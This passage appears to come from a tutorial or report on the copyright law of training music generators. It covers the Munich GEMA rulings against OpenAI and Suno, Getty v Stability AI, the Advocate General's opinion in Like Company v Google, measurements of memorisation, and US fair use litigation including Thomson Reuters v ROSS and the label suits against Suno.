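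The contest that Hsieh and colleagues ran in 2026 gives a more encouraging comparison. Twelve teams submitted generators, and 35 volunteers rated ten-second clips from the six finalists and from the smallest version of MusicGen, which was not competing for prizes. On a scale from 1 to 5, MusicGen averaged 3.54 and the best finalist 3.34. The gap is small, since individual ratings varied by about one point.

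The best finalist also trained on only 464 hours of music, because its team used just the first thirty seconds of each track. MusicGen's developers had more than forty times as much. This suggests that better methods can largely make up for having less music, at least for short instrumental clips.

But the comparison favours the newer models in some ways. The teams had three more years of research to draw on, and the winning model had 2.4 billion weights, compared with MusicGen's 300 million. The rules also allowed ready-made audio codecs and captioning models, so the contestants may have depended indirectly on commercial recordings.

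The automatic scores also need careful interpretation. One finalist, trained on the full 3,777 hours, beat every version of MusicGen on a measure of similarity to real music. However, the organisers took their sample of real music from MTG-Jamendo, the collection all the contestants had trained on. MusicGen was still better at matching the typed description.

Companies that can afford both kinds of data seem to think licensed music is better. For the small versions of Stable Audio 3, Stability AI began with a mixture of CC recordings from Freesound and licensed audio from AudioSparx, a music library. In the final stages it used only AudioSparx for the music model and only Freesound for the sound-effects model. This choice reflects the practical judgement of experienced developers, though AudioSparx may simply have had more music and better descriptions.

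*Woosh* (2026), a report on a sound-effects generator, describes a similar split. Its developers trained a public version of their audio compressor on open recordings and a private one on about 5,500 hours of commercial audio, including studio-quality effects. Even comparing these two versions would not isolate the effect of the licence, because the private recordings also differed in quality and content.

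The tutorial likewise concludes that, across the field, measuring the effect of licensed data would require a controlled comparison. A team would have to train the same design on two datasets with the same number of hours and similar genres, sound quality and captions, then ask listeners to judge complete songs with singing. A company with a licensed catalogue could run that experiment now, but a university would first have to get access to one.

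## Does a trained model contain the songs? Rulings in Germany, Britain and the EU

If a model has memorised a commercial song, the model may itself be a copy of that song. An exception that lets people copy music to analyse it may not cover a copy that remains after the analysis has finished. Developers who train only on public-domain music do not face this legal problem.

The place of training would then matter less. A company could train its model in Japan, where the law is permissive, and still infringe copyright in Germany by storing the model on a server there.

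Most of what a music generator learns is probably general, such as how bass lines usually move under a chorus, and no songwriter owns that. The dispute is about the songs it has memorised. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich, ruling on different models, reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains the works it learned from.

### Article 4 and the three-step test

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is the general mining exception. It lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for any purpose, unless the owners have opted out. German judges cite it as section 44b of the German Copyright Act.

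The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 excuses copies made for that purpose. A court therefore has to decide whether a song generator is meant to produce information, and whether a song that ends up in the weights is a copy made for mining. Article 4 excuses only copying, so even if it covered a song in the weights, the developer would need another justification for letting the public retrieve it.

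The three-step test limits how broadly judges can interpret the exception. Under the first step, they consider whether mining is still a special case when it includes training a commercial song generator. Under the second, they consider whether such training conflicts with the normal exploitation of the songs. Rights holders can now cite the training licences that GEMA and STIM sell as evidence that it does. But this argument is partly circular, because by the same reasoning any exception that spares a developer from buying a licence would conflict with the market for licences.

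The third step, unreasonable prejudice to the owner's legitimate interests, depends more on evidence. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) stresses that the harm must be unreasonable and the interests legitimate, and argues that economists are better placed than lawyers to show both.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

GEMA sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Conventus Law's *Germany*. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could output complete lyrics in response to very simple prompts, according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* by the Swiss collecting society SUISA (2025). On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims.

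The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, according to PwC's *LG München*, so the judges concluded that the model's parameters contained them in full, which made the model a copy in law. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

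OpenAI relied on the mining exception. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted this defence for the copies OpenAI made to build the training data, but not for training the model itself.

The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA had argued that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights when it altered their lyrics and still credited them. The court also saw no need to consult the EU's highest court, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

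Wyczik objects that some of the evidence was thin, since the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus to infer that the model was a copy. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a chorus of stock phrases, which a model might generate without having memorised it, but very weak for a complete Grönemeyer lyric.

### *GEMA v Suno*

Lyrics are convenient evidence because anyone can compare two texts. In its case against Suno, GEMA had to prove the same thing about music. The six compositions were Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", and four older hits: "Forever Young", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA left the lyrics out of its claim, so the dispute concerned melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026).

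Conventus Law gives the most detailed account of the judgment of 31 July 2026. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on millions of complete recordings, including these six songs. It bundled each recording with its title, genre and lyrics, then turned the audio into tokens. This step rounds the values and discards fine detail, so the finished model contains only weights and no recordings.

GEMA therefore had to use the model's outputs to show what the model contained. It entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, with no instructions about the tune, and repeated each prompt between four and 176 times. It used 338 prompts across the six works. It then submitted the outputs that were most strikingly similar to the originals, according to Simmons & Simmons.

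Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by entering full lyrics. The judges agreed that lyrics constrain music a little, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but this doesn't determine the melody. The words of "Amazing Grace", for example, fit the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". The judges reasoned that if a prompt containing only lyrics, a title and a style brought back the original melody, the melody must have come from the model.

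They also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, since the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct, but choosing the best of many results makes a coincidence easier to find. If a chance resemblance occurred once in a thousand tries, 176 tries would have about a one-in-six chance of producing one. A long melody is far less likely to match note for note by chance, so chance remains a poor explanation for a whole song, though Suno's objection is stronger for a short refrain.

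Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. That may well be true, but 1% of a million recordings is 10,000 songs, and GEMA's claim concerned only six. Research also links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set, an effect Suno itself had described for popular songs. One would therefore expect a model to memorise a hit that people have uploaded to YouTube hundreds of times.

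The judges refused to appoint an expert and compared the music themselves, note by note, as average listeners. They found that the output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" copied both the melody and the way the composition builds. They had described the model in the OpenAI case as copying the lyrics completely, but here they held that part of the content was enough, because audio models discard detail by design. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which also keeps only what people can hear.

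#### Why the mining exception failed

The Munich court accepted that Article 4 can apply to training generative AI. The statistical patterns a model learns are the kind of information mining is meant to produce, and the exception covers the format conversions and back-ups needed to get them. But memorising a song goes beyond analysis. Morrison Foerster describes this as a distinction between two phases, with the exception covering the preparation of the material but not the copies inside the model.

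Suno asked the court to extend the exception to those copies by analogy. The judges refused because songwriters receive no payment under the exception, and lawmakers had accepted this assuming that mining would barely affect songwriters. The judges also rejected Suno's defence on the separate ground that the company lacked lawful access to the songs.

The judges also said that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This could affect many other developers because, taken literally, it would make Article 4 useless to any company that cannot rule out memorisation by its generator. It is also in tension with the court's own view that the exception covers training in principle. An appeal court could drop the statement and still find against Suno, because the generator did reproduce the six songs.

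Suno also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The court replied that the summary is meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights, so publishing one does not replace a licence.

#### Who was responsible for the outputs

GEMA's claim failed under the right of making available, which requires that people can access a song at a time they choose. The judges were not satisfied that someone who might need 176 prompts to retrieve a song could do so. GEMA succeeded instead under a broader right of communication to the public. The judges held that Suno infringed this right simply by offering a model from which users could retrieve the songs, even if nobody did.

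They also held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs, because the prompts were open-ended and Suno had chosen the data and trained the model. Conventus Law points out that other providers might still avoid responsibility. If a model produces a protected tune only when a user hums it or spells out the notes, a court would have to consider the provider's responsibility separately.

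#### The training in the United States

The judges researched US law themselves, instead of hearing an expert, to assess the copying done in America. They found that the downloads, conversions and back-ups were reproductions, but left open whether the weights were also copies under American law. They rejected fair use on every factor, mainly because the songs reappeared in the model's outputs. In the two American rulings that developers cite most often, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, the claimants had not shown that outputs reproduced their works.

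Reed Smith (2026) notes that only collecting societies such as GEMA can use the German jurisdiction rule the court relied on, so a label or publisher could not use it to sue in Munich over training in the United States. The judgment does not address whether American courts would recognise or enforce it.

Suno must disclose how it has used the works since 1 July 2023 and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. GEMA limited both claims to four of the six songs. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model, and it is unclear whether the injunction covers later versions. The judges again declined to refer questions to the EU's highest court. The judgment is not final, and Conventus Law expects any appeal to focus on the training in America, the standard for memorisation and the 176 prompts.

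### *Getty v Stability AI*

The British case was about photographs, but the legal question was similar. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained abroad, so Getty argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" and that Stability AI had broken British law by importing it.

In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected this. It accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an article and therefore could be an infringing copy. But it held that a copy must contain the work, or have contained it at some point, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. As Wyczik quotes the judgment, the model did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images.

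The London and Munich rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges recognisable versions of six songs, whereas the London court found no memorisation in the model it considered. Simmons & Simmons therefore expects results to depend heavily on the particular model and how it generates outputs. A British judge who heard a recognisable version of "Daddy Cool" generated by a model might not feel bound to reach the same result as in *Getty*.

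The courts also seem to disagree about the law. The Munich judges considered it enough that a machine can make the work perceptible again, no matter how the information is scattered through the weights. The London judgment puts more emphasis on what the weights store. Under the London approach, a developer might admit that a model can produce a song but still deny that the model file is a copy of it.

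Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to reverse the result. The hearing was due to begin on 10 November.

### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. It had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, and it sued after a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. The publisher relied on the EU right that press publishers have over online uses of their publications, which is separate from copyright, and told the court that it was not claiming copyright in the articles. A court in Budapest then referred four questions to the EU court, two of them about training.

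Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical, as nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher's right would not cover it.

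In May 2025, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the facts and Article 4 "spurious at best".

According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Szpunar still answered the training questions, and his long answers helped bring the opinion to 240 numbered points. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that he will sometimes give only a provisional view on hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases.

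He considers that training involves acts of reproduction, so developers need an exception, and that Article 4 generally provides one. He also concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4 because, in his analysis, training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice owners. Critics of unlicensed training often rely on that test, so his conclusion would matter a great deal if the judges adopted it.

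Szpunar examines the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training, but discusses both under the heading that training involves reproduction. That general statement cannot establish that a particular model's weights contain a particular song, so the owner would still have to prove it, as GEMA did.

Szpunar sets two limits on the exception. Developers must have lawful access to the works, which rules out using pirate sites or bypassing technical protection, as KIberblick reports. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Suno would fail the first condition because of how it got the songs, so the EU judges could adopt Szpunar's generous view of training without helping Suno much. OpenAI might gain more, because the Munich court rejected its defence on the ground that the exception does not extend to the model.

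Most of the opinion deals with chatbots that fetch an article and reuse it in an answer. Szpunar thinks such an answer can infringe the reproduction right if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. For the right of making available, the wording must be recognisable "systematically". The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it fails to take credible and effective measures against them. The example given by Like Company probably fails this test, because Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

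If judges applied the same approach to music, a generator that returned a protected melody once in 176 tries would probably not be doing so systematically, while one that returned it every fourth try might be. But Szpunar was discussing news articles that a chatbot retrieves live, and a melody held in a model's weights raises different questions.

The Court need not follow him. It has begun deliberating but has set no date for judgment. It may well not address whether a model is a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025) called that question "tricky" in July 2025 and predicted that the Court could leave it aside.

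### Where legal scholars disagree

Stober and Dornis, whose article on AI training discusses music in particular, argue that training a generative model is fundamentally different from text and data mining. They say mining extracts information about works, while training teaches a model how the works express things so that it can generate similar material. They consider memorisation a further infringement that neither the mining exception nor fair use would excuse. Rosati comes close to this position by treating mining as only one part of training.

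The directive's wording makes their first argument difficult. It defines mining by its results, in a non-exhaustive list that expressly includes patterns. Even the Munich judges, who were not sympathetic to Suno, accepted that learned patterns are information. The argument about memorisation is much stronger, because knowing which chords songs like "Forever Young" tend to use does not require keeping its melody.

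*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues more cautiously that training may involve reproduction, and that offering outputs through a public interface may be communication to the public.

Guadamuz (2026), by contrast, argues in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* that weights are not copies. Google, the defendant in *Like Company*, funded a study of the case that he co-wrote, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026). The funding is relevant, especially since courts often consult legal scholarship on new questions, but it does not make the study's arguments wrong. According to Mezei and colleagues, the European Copyright Society, which also urged the judges to be cautious, states that no stakeholder funds or instructs it.

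Wyczik offers the most specific alternative to the Munich approach. On his account, a copy exists only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. Otherwise, almost anything that leads to a work, including a web link, could count as a copy. The test is sensible, but it may not help Suno, because GEMA got the melodies by typing in lyrics and a style, which is a normal way to use a song generator.

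Wyczik also thinks OpenAI could rely on an older EU exception for the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". The Munich court rejected this because it thought the other material had to be a work itself. Wyczik points out that the English, French and German texts all use words broader than "work", which seems a fair reading. The inclusion is harder to call incidental when a company sells access to a model that makes songs and can reproduce the song in question.

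The IPKat, the blog that published his post, later highlighted an adviser's remark in another case that incidental copies are still copies, and called the discussion of memorisation "possibly inflated". If every copy made for training needs an exception, a copyright owner can challenge the training without proving that the model memorised anything. But memorisation still matters a great deal when the training happened in another country and only the model crossed the border.

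### How much do models memorise?

Neither Munich case measured how often models memorise songs. GEMA picked famous works and kept the best matches, which is a reasonable way to prove infringement, but we can learn little from it about the other songs in the training data. Its test shows only that six songs were reproduced, at rates between roughly one in four tries and one in 176.

Researchers usually give a model the beginning of a training example and count how often its continuation matches the original. In 2023 a Google team tested its music generator MusicLM this way. They gave it up to ten seconds of a training track as tokens and compared the five seconds it generated next with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately.

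These figures are low, but they don't translate easily into legal terms. If a generator sang the melody of "Rasputin" in a new key with a different voice, few of the tokens would match, but a judge might still recognise the song. An average over the whole training set also hides the difference between a hit that appears hundreds of times and an album track that appears once. On the other hand, ten seconds of the recording is a much stronger prompt than a title and some lyrics, so a model that can continue a track after hearing it may never produce the tune for an ordinary user.

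Wyczik cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could therefore hold about 450 megabytes, far less than the hundreds of gigabytes or more in its training data. Wyczik concludes that models cannot store entire works verbatim.

That conclusion goes too far. The estimate shows that a model cannot store everything, but 450 megabytes is plenty of room for selected works, especially compositions, which are small. If two bytes recorded the pitch and length of each note, a melody of 300 notes would take 600 bytes, and 450 megabytes could hold 750,000 such melodies. A real model doesn't store melodies this way and needs most of its capacity for other things, but its size alone cannot rule out that it has stored six melodies.

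Huang and colleagues, whom Wyczik also cites, found that memorised text is spread across many parameters and depends on the model's general language ability. So an engineer probably could not locate the song in one part of the model file. Whether that prevents the model from being a copy is a legal question, which the Munich judges answered by comparing the model to compressed files.

### Evidence and rulings that could settle it

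Wyczik asks courts to demand more systematic proof, including evidence of how repeatable an extraction is, how long a passage the model can reproduce and how much probability it assigns to the original sequence. For music, a comparison group would help most. A tester could choose a few hundred songs at random from the training data and a few hundred similar songs released after training ended. The tester would use the same kind of prompt and the same number of tries for each song. Listeners who did not know which group a song came from would then judge whether the output reproduced its melody.

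If listeners recognised the older songs and almost never the newer ones, neither the lyrics nor luck could explain the difference. The test would also show how often listeners recognise ordinary songs as well as hits, and repeating it with different numbers of duplicates in the training data would show how much removing duplicates lowers that rate. A university could do this with an open model whose training data is public. To test Suno's older models, researchers would need the list of training songs, which only the company has.

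A test like this can show what a model has memorised, but judges must decide whether Article 4 covers that memorisation. The EU's highest court may not decide this in *Like Company* if it follows its adviser and treats the training questions as hypothetical. The OpenAI appeal raises the question directly, because OpenAI's models demonstrably returned the lyrics. The Munich appeal judges could refer it to the EU's highest court, although the lower court twice saw no need to.

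## Does generated music replace the recordings? The fair use dispute in the United States

Most generated songs probably don't repeat any melody from the training data, but in the United States they can still count against the developer. Judges deciding whether copying was fair use must consider how it affects the market for the copied works, and labels and publishers say that generated songs take listeners and royalties from human ones. As of early December 2026, no American court has decided whether training a song generator is fair use.

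### The same 10,000 tracks in two projects

The US Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative. The Supreme Court has described a transformative use as one that "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", a description quoted by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

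Suppose the doctoral student in Boston copies 10,000 commercial tracks to train a genre classifier, and a company copies the same tracks to train a song generator that it sells by subscription.

| Factor | University genre classifier | Commercial song generator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Non-commercial research. The output is the name of a genre. | Commercial. The output is a song. |
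| Nature of the works | Creative, which favours the owners | Creative, which favours the owners |
| Amount used | Whole tracks, though clips might be enough | Whole tracks |
| Effect on the market | Nobody plays the name of a genre instead of a song | People may play generated songs instead of the tracks |

The nature of the works is identical in both projects, and the amount copied is similar. Judges often accept the copying of whole works if a legitimate purpose requires it. The projects differ mainly in their purpose and their effect on the market.

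The company and a label can dispute the generator's purpose. The company can argue that extracting patterns from recordings is very different from playing them, while the label can argue that the recordings and the generated songs both exist to entertain people. If a judge finds some merit in both arguments, the outcome may depend on market harm.

A lost sale counts as market harm only if the new work replaces the original. The Supreme Court explained this in 1994, in a case about 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parody may ruin demand for the original by mocking it, but copyright law does not count that harm. Judges must also ask what would happen if many people did the same thing, so a small developer cannot rely on its small market share.

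A generator could replace a song by reproducing it, and nobody disputes that this counts as market harm. Owners also claim lost fees from training licences as harm, although this argument is partly circular, as it is under Europe's three-step test. The biggest disagreement is about market dilution, the theory that very many new songs can reduce demand for existing ones without copying any of them.

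### *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on market dilution

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, that training language models on authors' books was fair use. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that in *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the use "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the books. The authors also argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

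In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's use so transformative that the thirteen authors suing Meta had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from a website that tracks AI copyright cases. They lost because they had no evidence of such harm. But Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to schooling, because a school does not enable one person to produce countless competing books with very little effort. He expected that copyright owners who could prove market dilution would often win.

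Chhabria also expected dilution to affect some authors more than others. Many generated mysteries might hardly reduce sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but they could keep readers from noticing the next Agatha Christie. The same is probably true of music. The labels are suing largely over established recordings, but unknown songwriters and composers of background music may have more to lose.

Chhabria's criticism of the schoolchildren comparison is sound, because the owners are complaining about the scale of the output. But it doesn't settle the legal question, because copyright normally lets anyone compete with a work as long as they don't copy its expression. The owners' best reply is that the developer did copy their expression during training, and that the fourth factor covers the consequences of that copying. No appeal court has yet chosen between the two positions, and neither judge's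 ruling binds other judges.

The two judges did agree that authors cannot count lost training licence fees as market harm. If other courts follow them, the labels' deals with Suno and Udio will help their case less than one might expect.

### *Thomson Reuters v ROSS*

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports the first ruling by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, which the Third Circuit issued on 29 September 2026. The defendant, ROSS, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several graded answers. They took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw.

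In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

ROSS had pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges still found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find the law. ROSS could have written its training questions from ten million free court opinions, and copied the headnotes only because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The trial judge had counted the amount copied in ROSS's favour, according to the law firm Klehr, but the appeal judges counted it against ROSS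 because the company took more than it needed.

The judges also found market harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative, and some law firms had switched.

The music industry saw early on that the case mattered to it. The Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association filed a joint brief supporting Thomson Reuters, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, while EFF supported ROSS. The ruling has divided commentators along similar lines. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

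The reasoning about purpose applies fairly easily to song generators. Suno also says that the public never sees its training copies, and its product is likewise the same kind of thing as the works it copied. Songs are more creative than headnotes, which makes the second factor better for the labels than it was for Thomson Reuters.

The reasoning about market harm applies less well to generated music. ROSS set out to replace one product, whereas a generated ballad competes with ballads in general. The labels would therefore still need a judge to accept market dilution as a form of harm. The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and the main music cases are in Massachusetts, New York and California.

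*ROSS* also shows that a developer can lose even if its software doesn't generate anything. A company that copied a rival's hand-written descriptions of songs to train its own tagging service would be in nearly the same position as ROSS, even though its software only adds labels. The student's classifier is safer because it doesn't compete with the songs or with anyone's catalogue of labels.

### The Copyright Office's 2025 report

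A month before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the U.S. Copyright Office took the owners' side on dilution. In its report on training, which does not bind judges, the Office admits that this is "uncharted territory" but argues that the fourth factor covers harm from generated works that resemble the training data only in style. It expects the speed and scale of generation to increase competition for sales and make human work harder to find, and notes that generated songs can also dilute royalty pools.

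The report uses audio models to show how the first factor depends on what a model is for. The office considers training on recordings to generate new ones at best modestly transformative, because the original and generated recordings both serve listeners who want entertainment. It considers training a similar model to remove distortion from recordings more transformative. Most tools that music information retrieval labs build, such as beat trackers and chord detectors, are closer to the distortion-removal model.

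When companies reuse research datasets, the Copyright Office looks at the purpose of each use rather than the status of the user, because a company can release a dataset purely for research and a non-profit can copy works for a commercial purpose. A music company that trains a generator on a university's dataset therefore could not rely on the university's research purpose. The university itself might have trouble relying on that purpose if it had built the dataset for the company from the start.

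The Copyright Office is stricter than the two California judges about licence fees. It thinks copying without a licence should count against developers under the fourth fair use factor when they can readily buy a suitable one. If courts applied that view to analysis tools, it could hurt universities as well as companies, since GEMA already sells a dataset for training such tools.

### *Concord v Anthropic*

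The American music case that is furthest along is about lyrics. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, say that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee, in California, to decide the legal issues without a trial, which is called summary judgment.

According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), music publishers suing Anthropic say Claude reproduced their lyrics on request, along with distorted versions and newly written substitutes. They argue that Anthropic trained Claude partly to answer such requests, and that generated lyrics are flooding streaming services. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content", and say the company added safeguards only after they sued.

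PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) sets out the company's reply. Anthropic says it collected the lyrics incidentally with other text from the web, that it trained on billions of other works, and that the training was transformative. It says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs they complain about. It also argues that the person who types a prompt, not the company, infringes, and that the publishers have no right to a market in training licences.

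Universal, one of the publishers, told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Of Anthropic's evidence, this statement is the most awkward for the publishers, because it weakens the claim that dilution is already costing Universal much money. But companies have reason to reassure investors and to emphasise their losses in court. A loss too small to matter to Universal could also still matter to an individual songwriter.

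The publishers answered in August that it is enough for harm to be likely if the use became widespread, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court looked for a particular justification when a copier's purpose was much the same as the original's. The publishers apply this to Anthropic's claim that it does not need their lyrics, arguing that if it had no particular need for them, it had no justification for copying them.

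That argument is somewhat persuasive for a system that writes lyrics. But if judges applied it to every large dataset, it would also count against uses whose purpose is plainly different from that of the music, because almost no single work is necessary to a large dataset. The student's classifier is one such use, and it would work just as well without any particular track.

The publishers have one clear advantage over the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, who did not prove that the models gave users infringing copies of their books. If Claude returned a song's lyrics to someone who asked for them, that output could directly replace a licensed lyrics website. Lee could find that those outputs infringed and still hold that the training was fair use.

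At the first hearing, on 21 October 2026, Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of output. These remarks point to different outcomes and are poor guides to the result.

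Lee does not seem to have ruled on the 499 songs by early December. In November, a judge ruled in a separate lawsuit, in which publishers accuse Anthropic and Amodei of copying the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. According to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, the judge dismissed those claims but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

### *UMG v Suno*

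The case against Suno in Massachusetts is the more direct test for music generators. Universal and Sony are still suing after Warner settled, and Suno has admitted most of the facts about its copying. In its first answer to the lawsuit in 2024, Suno said it had trained its program on tens of millions of recordings and that the labels presumably owned some of them, according to Music Business Worldwide. It has asked the court to keep the total number of audio files secret, according to the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

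The labels' original complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings. Once the labels had access to the training data, they searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their sound. In May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings, which they described as "only a small fraction" of the matches. Suno objected that this would delay a decision on fair use after two years of gathering evidence. In June, a New York judge refused a similar request from Sony to add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in its case against Udio.

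Judge Dennis Saylor refused the labels' request in August but suggested that they file a separate case. They did so on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The new suit also challenges v6, the models that Suno says it trained without the two companies' music. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed recordings. If the labels prove this, replacing an old model with a licensed one may not end a developer's liability.

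The number of recordings matters because a court can award statutory damages for each work without proof of the owner's actual loss. These damages normally start at $750 and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the second suit, the total would range from about $45 million to $9 billion. The upper figure is well above Suno's recent valuation of $5.4 billion, though a court is unlikely to award the maximum for every recording.

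Suno answered the second suit in October. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno again admitted training on millions of recordings, including audio from YouTube, and pleaded fair use, arguing that it copied them behind the scenes to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, that is, of trying to extend a monopoly over music beyond what copyright gives them. The parties also dispute whether taking audio from YouTube broke separate rules about technical locks.

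PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the new case until he decides fair use in the original one. On the same day, Saylor set a new timetable for the original case, with initial expert reports due on 28 January 2027 and motions for summary judgment due on 22 June. He will therefore probably not rule on fair use before the second half of 2027, and a settlement could end the case first.

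Meanwhile a German court has already applied US law to Suno's training and rejected fair use, but its view does not bind Saylor.

### Why the labels attack the training copies

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording can stop people from copying its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them. The new recording must consist "entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". A tribute band can therefore imitate every drum fill and vocal mannerism of a famous record without infringing the label's copyright, although it may need a licence for the song.

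If a generator creates its audio from scratch, section 114(b) probably allows its imitations as well. A label would have a claim if the output reused sounds from the original, as a sample does, or if the model had memorised part of the recording closely enough to play it back. But a label cannot win simply by showing that a track sounds like one of its artists.

The labels focus on the copies of the actual recordings that Suno made before it generated anything. Suno admits making these copies on a huge scale. The labels' first complaint included outputs resembling well-known hits, such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", mainly as evidence that Suno had trained on the originals.

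Section 114(b) applies only to sound recordings, so it does not limit music publishers. This is one reason the publishers' case against Anthropic includes claims about outputs, while the labels' case against Suno is mostly about training.

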